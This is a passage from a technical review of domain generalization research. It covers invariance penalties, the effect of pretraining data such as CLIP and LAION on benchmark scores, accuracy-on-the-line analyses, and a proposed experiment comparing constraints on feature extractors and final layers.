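The calculation needs no labels from the new hospital. In general, *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* writes the probability of a label as

$$P_e(y\mid x)=\rho_y\big(x,\psi_e(x)\big),$$

where $\rho_y$ is the same in every domain and $\psi_e$ can be estimated from unlabelled data. In the example, $\psi_e$ is the average marker at each age and $\rho_y$ is the formula that turns it into a probability. If the marker depends only on the disease, the same calculation without age gives the overall frequency of the disease. A researcher can then correct the final layer's constants for a change in label frequencies.

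The method depends on a demanding causal assumption. With $C$ classes, the exact version needs $C-1$ such variables: one for a yes-or-no diagnosis, six for PACS and 344 for DomainNet. The paper also proposes an approximate version that needs fewer. The variables in $x$ must include every other direct cause of the markers and nothing that the label affects. The paper tests the method on simulated data and on data from a laboratory optical device, so it is unclear whether a deep network's features could meet these conditions.

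The approaches therefore need different things from the new domain:

| Approach | What must hold in the new domain | Data needed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment within classes | Each class produces the same features as in training | None |
| MESSI | The router sends images to experts whose features still work for them | None |
| Domain-informed ERM | The description is related to the labelling rule as in training | A description or unlabelled inputs |
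| LADDER | Similar styles mean similar labelling rules, and a training domain is close | Unlabelled inputs |
| Partial invariance | The label affects certain measured variables as in training | Unlabelled inputs |

### The limits of stable features in medical scans

Even stable features may not contain enough information. In the fibre-network research on joint contrastive and classification training, features could be compact within each class without separating the classes well. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about segmentation, the task of marking an organ or tumour in a three-dimensional scan.

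They divide the input into stable information $X_s$, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, and unstable information $X_u$, whose relation to the label can change. If the unstable part adds something in every domain, then

$$H_e(Y\mid X_s,X_u)<H(Y\mid X_s),$$

where $H$ measures the uncertainty that remains about the label. A network that uses only stable features therefore can't match the best predictor that uses both.

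But that best predictor depends on the domain $e$, and nobody knows it before seeing labels from $e$. On the reversed colours of Colored MNIST, for example, using colour as well as shape helps only if the classifier accounts for the reversal. The inequality proves a limit on how well stable features alone can predict, but it doesn't show how to exceed that limit safely.

Their method, MaskGen, gives the network both the original scan and features from a frozen network that Diaz and colleagues found to be approximately stable. During training it randomly hides some of these inputs, so the network can't rely on the scan alone. The table gives validation scores for the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect:

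| What changes | Stable features only | Scan and stable features, nothing hidden | Scan and stable features, best masking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 64.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 |
| Brain tumours, new type of MRI | 41.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 |
| Brain vessels, CT to MRI | 51.7 | 49.0 | 52.2 |
| Hearts, mild to severe disease | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| Abdominal MRI, new imaging phase | 54.7 | 51.8 | 60.6 |
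| Prostates, new hospital | 83.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 |

Without masking, adding the scan to the stable features lowered the score on three of the six datasets. With masking, the combination scored higher than the stable features alone on all six, although choosing the best of three masking rates on the same validation data gave the combination a slight advantage. Unstable information can therefore be worth keeping, but only if the network is kept from relying on it too heavily.

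### When protection is worth the cost

Defenders of invariance can accept all this and reply that protecting against the worst case requires giving up some accuracy. Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM for new domains in which the spurious features might change arbitrarily. On Colored MNIST, a model that follows colour instead of shape could gain 20 points of accuracy in a new domain, or lose 65 if the colours reverse. If these are the only two possibilities, following shape has the higher expected accuracy whenever the chance of a reversal exceeds 24%. Someone who cares only about the worst case should follow shape even if a reversal is very unlikely. Diaz and colleagues partly agree, since they describe the stable inputs as a floor on performance.

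This defence doesn't justify every kind of alignment. Matching whole feature distributions when label frequencies differ between domains causes errors without protecting against anything. Invariance also offers little protection when the labelling rule varies. In the example with two groups of annotators, even the relation between the sentence and its label differs between groups, so a strict invariance condition would exclude the sentence and leave nothing to base a prediction on.

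Removing differences between domains is most justified when the differences are unrelated to the label, as with the colour of a stain, or when a feature's meaning might reverse and nothing in the new domain would reveal it. Even then, the penalty should be moderate. On the tumour patches, Galstyan and colleagues found that features that failed to separate the classes at the test hospital became the largest source of error later in training, and a heavy penalty could make this worse.

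Keeping domain information makes more sense when the labelling rule varies between domains and something observable indicates how. The online retailer whose promotion reversed the meaning of a discount could have kept the discount as a feature by recording whether each customer arrived before or after the promotion, if its training data had covered both periods. But all of its training customers had arrived before the promotion, so neither a domain description nor a comparison between training domains could have revealed the reversal.

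## What the benchmarks can and cannot decide

Researchers on every side of these disputes support their case with benchmark scores. But a method can score higher because its network's pretraining covered the test domain, because the dataset doesn't penalise spurious features, or because its developers tuned it better than the baseline. If so, the score is not evidence about which part of the network to constrain.

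### Pretraining that already covers the test domain

A network pretrained on ImageNet has had little exposure to sketches. CLIP's training images come from all over the web and include a great many drawings. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, examined how far scores on DomainBed's datasets depend on what such a network has already learned. (The same group developed ERM++.)

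They used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP with an image encoder $f_I$ and a text encoder $f_T$. Before any training on the benchmark, they measured how well each test image $x$ matches a phrase $t_y$ that contains its correct label, such as "a photo of a dog":

$$a(x,y)=\frac{f_I(x)\cdot f_T(t_y)}{\lVert f_I(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(t_y)\rVert}.$$

They then trained the network on the other domains and checked which test images it classified correctly. Accuracy was almost zero for some of the lowest alignment scores and nearly perfect for the highest. The similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data predicted accuracy much less well. Having similar images in pretraining therefore seems to matter less than having learned to match them with the right words.

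Teterwak and colleagues split the test images at a score of 0.21. They discarded images below 0.15, where many labels are wrong, and above 0.4, where the image often contains the label as written text. These are the accuracies, averaged over five datasets except in the last column:

| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images | All images | PACS, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP without further training | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% | 97.0% |
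| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% | 85.2% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% | 83.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 72.0% | 47.7% | 66.3% | 88.4% |
| SWAD | 78.6% | 51.1% | 72.2% | 92.4% |
| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% | 96.8% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% | 97.2% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 97.2% |

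CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones and uses the text encoder in its loss. It closes about two thirds of the gap between ERM and a network also trained on the test domain when the images are well aligned, but only about one third when they are poorly aligned. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features and learn few new ones.

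However, the split doesn't cleanly separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Even a model trained on the test domain reaches only 75.8% accuracy on the poorly aligned images, so they are harder anyway, perhaps because the labelled object is often small. Teterwak and colleagues also placed the threshold where accuracy starts to rise, which guarantees some difference between the two groups. CLIPood still beats ERM by ten points on the poorly aligned images, so its advantage isn't limited to images that OpenCLIP already matched well.

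PACS leaves almost no room for improvement. Without further training, OpenCLIP assigns each image to the class whose phrase has the vector most similar to the image's, which amounts to a linear final layer on frozen features. This scores 97.0%, only 0.2 points below a network trained on the test domain. Training with ERM lowers the score to 85.2%. MIRO avoided this kind of drop in the earlier experiments with CLIP. A method that keeps the network close to its starting point will therefore score well on PACS even if it constrains the wrong part of the network. TerraIncognita is more informative because OpenCLIP scores only 33.2% on it, compared with 58.5% for CLIPood and 92.4% for a network trained on the test domain.

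### Removing a style from the pretraining data

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of pretraining more directly in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* by changing the pretraining data. They took about 200 million captioned web images from LAION, a public collection, and labelled 19,000 of them by hand as photographs, renditions (such as sketches and paintings) or ambiguous. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest. With a strict threshold, this gave 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions.

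They then trained CLIP networks from scratch on equally large datasets. A network trained on photographs alone scored 36.9% on photographs and 22.0% on renditions. One trained on a random sample of the web images scored 37.6% and 40.7%. The random sample differs from the photographs in other ways, since it contains many ambiguous images. But replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions gave 37.3% and 40.5%, so the renditions alone can account for the difference.

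The result also explains why removing duplicates isn't enough. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had removed training images that closely resembled test images, and CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 11 million renditions had remained in that training set. They also found that in many standard test sets, at least 5% of the images came from the opposite domain. When they removed these images, the accuracy of the network trained on photographs fell further, to 17.8% on renditions.

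Retraining CLIP for every test is too expensive for most researchers. In *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned it on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, which they scored by how much the images and class names differ from ImageNet's. Fine-tuning helped less as the difference grew. On the datasets that differed most, every method that trained the whole network did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning.

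Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget the styles in DomainNet. They used gradient reversal to train the image encoder to make DomainNet images indistinguishable from random noise, while further training on captioned images preserved its other abilities. Accuracy on DomainNet's clip art fell from 64.3% to 53.0%, so the network forgot only part of what it knew. Starting from this network, they compared several methods, with these average accuracies over the 33 datasets:

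| Training on ImageNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.6% |
| DANN | 42.5% |
| CLIP-DCA | 48.6% |

Son and colleagues' own method, CLIP-DCA, adds a second output layer to the image encoder, trains this layer to recognise styles, and penalises correlations between its outputs and those of the layer used for classification. They describe this as keeping the encoder aware of domains and requiring invariance only at the final layer.

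The comparison between CLIP-DCA and DANN seems to favour constraining the final layer, but the two methods also use different penalties. CLIP-DCA also trains the whole network, so its penalty can change the encoder too. A better-controlled comparison within CLIP-DCA, with extra captioned images in training, gave 49.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, 49.1% with style recognition added, and 50.8% with both style recognition and the correlation penalty. This is decent evidence that the penalty helps, but it doesn't show which layers have to change.

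### Frozen features after different kinds of pretraining

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, found that pretraining can decide whether freezing the features looks like a good idea. They compared linear probing with fine-tuning for several pretrained networks, using ERM in both cases. These are the average accuracies on OfficeHome:

| Network and pretraining | Frozen features | Whole network trained |
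|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet with labels | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 (no labels) | 43.4% | 57.3% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR-v2 (no labels) | 7.5% | 53.8% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet with labels | 74.1% | 73.5% |
| Vision transformer, MoCo-v3 (no labels) | 61.0% | 68.0% |

Frozen features did better than full training for both networks pretrained with labels, but worse for all three pretrained without them. Freezing also generally did better the more a test domain resembled ImageNet. With the ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled images, frozen features scored 97.7% on the photographs in PACS, slightly above the 97.4% for full training, but only 45.9% on the sketches, where full training scored 77.1%.

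Yu and colleagues regard pretraining on ImageNet's labelled photographs as leakage of test information. If a network has already learned to classify the test images from those photographs, its score doesn't measure what it learned from the training domains. They therefore recommend starting from random weights or from pretraining without labels.

Their evidence that such pretraining reduces leakage is weaker than it looks, because a score of 7.5% on frozen SimCLR-v2 features may only mean that those features suit a linear layer badly. The network could still have learned a lot about photographs that helps once all its layers are trained. Pretraining without labels also doesn't remove any images, so it can't replace the kind of filtering that Mayilvahanan and colleagues did.

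Yu and colleagues' second recommendation is to test each trained network on several unseen domains. DomainBed lets researchers choose different settings for each test domain, and they can raise scores by using knowledge of the test results to narrow the search range. Settings that happen to suit one domain help less when the same network has to work in several. On three styles from DomainNet, choosing the settings with test data raised average accuracy by 0.82 points when each domain had its own settings, and by 0.53 when all three shared them. On three kinds of scene from NICO++, a dataset of objects in different surroundings, the gain fell from 0.49 points to 0.10. The ranking of ten algorithms also changed when Yu and colleagues reran them under the new rules.

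### Accuracy on the line

Even with clean pretraining data, a benchmark can reward a network for using spurious features. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many networks and found that those with higher accuracy on familiar data usually also had higher accuracy on new data. The relation was strong on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, FMoW's satellite images and iWildCam's camera-trap photos, and it held across architectures, training settings and amounts of data. It was weaker on Camelyon17 and some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10.

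On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar domains are also more accurate on new ones, whereas relying on spurious features should raise the first accuracy and lower the second. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks don't contain the harmful changes in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test for. Another reading is that spurious features rarely do harm in practice.

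*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier version of the argument, states that in a suitable benchmark the spurious correlation has to reverse in the new domain or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise. Benchmarks with such a reversal don't have a strong positive correlation between familiar-domain and new-domain accuracy.

Colored MNIST shows why. Suppose colour agrees with the label $q$% of the time in a new domain, and a network follows colour on a random share $s$ of the images and shape on the rest. Its accuracies, in percent, are

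$$\text{training domains: }75+10s,\qquad \text{new domain: }75+(q-75)s .$$

For each point of training-domain accuracy that the network gains by following colour more often, its accuracy in the new domain changes by $(q-75)/10$ points:

| Colour agrees with the label in the new domain | Accuracy if the network follows shape | Accuracy if it follows colour | Change per point of training-domain accuracy |
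|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 95% | $+2$ |
| 80% | 75% | 80% | $+0.5$ |
| 60% | 75% | 60% | $-1.5$ |
| 10% | 75% | 10% | $-6.5$ |

In the first two rows, a constraint that removes colour lowers the benchmark score even when it works perfectly. In the third row, colour still predicts the label better than chance, but too weakly to be worth relying on, so a robust model can score higher even if the correlation doesn't reverse.

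A test set can also contain both kinds of image. Suppose colour agrees with the label 95% of the time in one half of the new images and 60% in the other. The average is 77.5%, so networks that follow colour score slightly higher overall but do much worse on the second half. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for such groups in real benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, uses gradients to select test images on which networks with higher familiar-domain accuracy do worse. They report that these images sometimes make up more than half of the test set.

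A search through thousands of images could find such a group by chance. The selected images share recognisable content, which makes the finding more convincing, but the finding would be weak evidence if the pattern disappeared for networks not used in the search.

A benchmark without a positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy isn't necessarily good, either. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. To test a constraint, a researcher therefore has to know which feature changes and how, which is easy for coloured digits but difficult for photographs.

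Zhu and colleagues also give a more favourable explanation for ERM's success. They argue that ERM is hard to beat on standard image benchmarks because a single classifier works well in every domain. The benchmarks are a fair test for users whose domains are also like this, but users whose domains contain a reversal can't rely on them to choose a method.

A benchmark that does penalise the spurious feature can still leave little room between methods. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports results on a version of Colored MNIST with different amounts of training data:

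| Training images | ERM | IRM | Greyscale images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

IRM's lead shrinks from three points to one, and both leads are about as large as the spread between runs. The same paper suggests that methods aimed at spurious features do well when one simple feature shifts strongly, as in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, and less well when many features shift slightly, as in most of DomainBed. A method's score on one group of datasets is therefore a poor predictor of its score on the other.

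### The 2026 multimodal benchmark

Testing methods under equal conditions makes comparisons more trustworthy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of constraining one part of a network. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces MMDG-Bench, the largest recent attempt at equal conditions, for networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. The benchmark applies the approach of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz to nine methods, including ERM, on six datasets for recognising actions, diagnosing machine faults and judging sentiment.

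For each method and dataset, Dong and colleagues tried the default settings and ten random alternatives. They chose the best by training-domain validation, retrained it with two more random seeds and averaged the results. This took 7,402 networks over 95 combinations of training and test domains. The table gives average accuracies for ERM and three other methods, together with a network trained on the test domain:

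| Dataset and inputs | ERM | JAT | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens (cooking actions), video and sound | 59.8% | 63.0% | 63.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| HAC (actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures), video and sound | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 92.8% |
| HUST motor (machine faults), vibration and sound | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 99.9% |
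| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 62.3% | 75.2% |

JAT uses gradient reversal on the features, like DANN. MOOSA adds tasks that need no labels, such as predicting one kind of input from another. MBCD randomly drops inputs during training and learns from a running average of its own weights.

Dong and colleagues conclude that no specialised method is best everywhere, which is clearly right. MBCD, for example, ranks first on EPIC-Kitchens with video and sound and last on the machine faults. They also conclude that specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM. This seems too pessimistic, because both JAT and MOOSA beat ERM on average in all ten comparisons with several training domains, JAT by 0.5 to 4.1 points and MOOSA by 1.0 to 8.3. These comparisons share datasets and use only three seeds, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Still, they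 suggest that DANN's poor results on image benchmarks don't extend to every use of gradient reversal.

Pretraining also affects these results. A large CLIP network scored 91.1% on HAC without training on it, 20 points above the best of the nine methods. The same network scored only 33.0% on EPIC-Kitchens, far below ERM. HAC varies mostly in visual style, which CLIP's pretraining covers, whereas EPIC-Kitchens requires finer distinctions between actions.

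The benchmark wasn't designed to compare constraints on different layers. JAT, MOOSA and MBCD differ in their losses and extra components, so a difference in accuracy between them could come from any of these.

### An experiment that would isolate the part being constrained

A decisive comparison would keep the network and the penalty the same and change only which weights the penalty can move. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used one network, but they compared different penalties (feature, logit and rationale) and trained every layer. The DARE experiments kept the features fixed, so they didn't test a constraint on the feature extractor.

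Let $\Omega$ be a penalty that depends on the logits, such as the variance of the domains' losses in V-REx. A penalty on features alone would not work here, because it has no gradient for the final layer. With step size $\mu$, the updates are

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\mu\Big(\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta}+a\lambda\frac{\partial\Omega}{\partial\theta}\Big),\qquad w\leftarrow w-\mu\Big(\frac{\partial R}{\partial w}+b\lambda\frac{\partial\Omega}{\partial w}\Big),$$

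where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1. Setting $a=1$ and $b=0$ lets the penalty move only the extractor, while $a=0$ and $b=1$ lets it move only the final layer.

Even with $a=0$, the penalty affects the extractor indirectly, because the classification loss adapts the features to the altered final layer. The experiment therefore also needs frozen features, which gives six conditions:

| Extractor | What the penalty moves | What the condition tests |
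|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Ordinary training |
| Trained | Extractor | A constraint on the features |
| Trained | Final layer | A constraint on the final layer while the features adapt |
| Trained | Both | A constraint on the two together |
| Frozen | Nothing | Refitting the final layer without a constraint |
| Frozen | Final layer | A constraint on the final layer alone |

The frozen extractor should come from an ERM run on the same training domains. Yu and colleagues froze the pretrained features directly, so their frozen networks also lacked the benefit of training the extractor on the benchmark's images.

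Using the same $\lambda$ everywhere would be unfair, because the penalty's gradients for the two parts differ in size. Each condition should instead get the same number of random settings and the same rule for choosing among them. Comparing accuracies at equal values of $\Omega$ would also help, since one condition might otherwise win only because its penalty was stronger. With 20 settings and three repetitions, the six conditions require 360 networks per test domain. Five datasets with four test domains each would need 7,200 networks, about as many as Dong and colleagues trained, but a third of these would need only their final layer trained.

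Some datasets need more runs. If accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, the difference between two averages, each over $n$ runs, has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The original ERM results on Camelyon17 have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so a standard error of one point requires about 82 runs per condition. Chen and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 3.9 points when starting from a pretrained network, which reduces the requirement to about 30 runs.

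The experiment should include several kinds of shift and report each separately:

- **Appearance:** sketches as the test domain, with a network pretrained only on photographs, such as the one from Mayilvahanan and colleagues.
- **Label frequencies:** PACS resampled so that each class is common in some domains and rare in others.
- **A spurious feature:** coloured digits whose colours agree with the label 95%, 60% and 10% of the time in different test domains.
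- **A natural mixture:** hospitals or camera traps, where nobody controls which of these changes occur together.

In the test with reversed colours, training-domain validation would again tend to select a penalty too weak to have much effect. The results should therefore also include the best accuracy each condition can reach with test-domain validation.

Refitting the final layer of every trained network using data from the test domain would help explain any difference. Suppose the penalty raises accuracy when it can change the feature extractor. If accuracy after the refit rises too, the features probably contain more useful information about the test domain. If only accuracy before the refit rises, the penalty has probably made existing information easier for the final layer to use. If Rosenfeld and colleagues are right, a good penalty should achieve most of the gain even with the features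 frozen. Repeating the experiment with a second penalty, such as IRMv1, would show whether the answer depends on the penalty.
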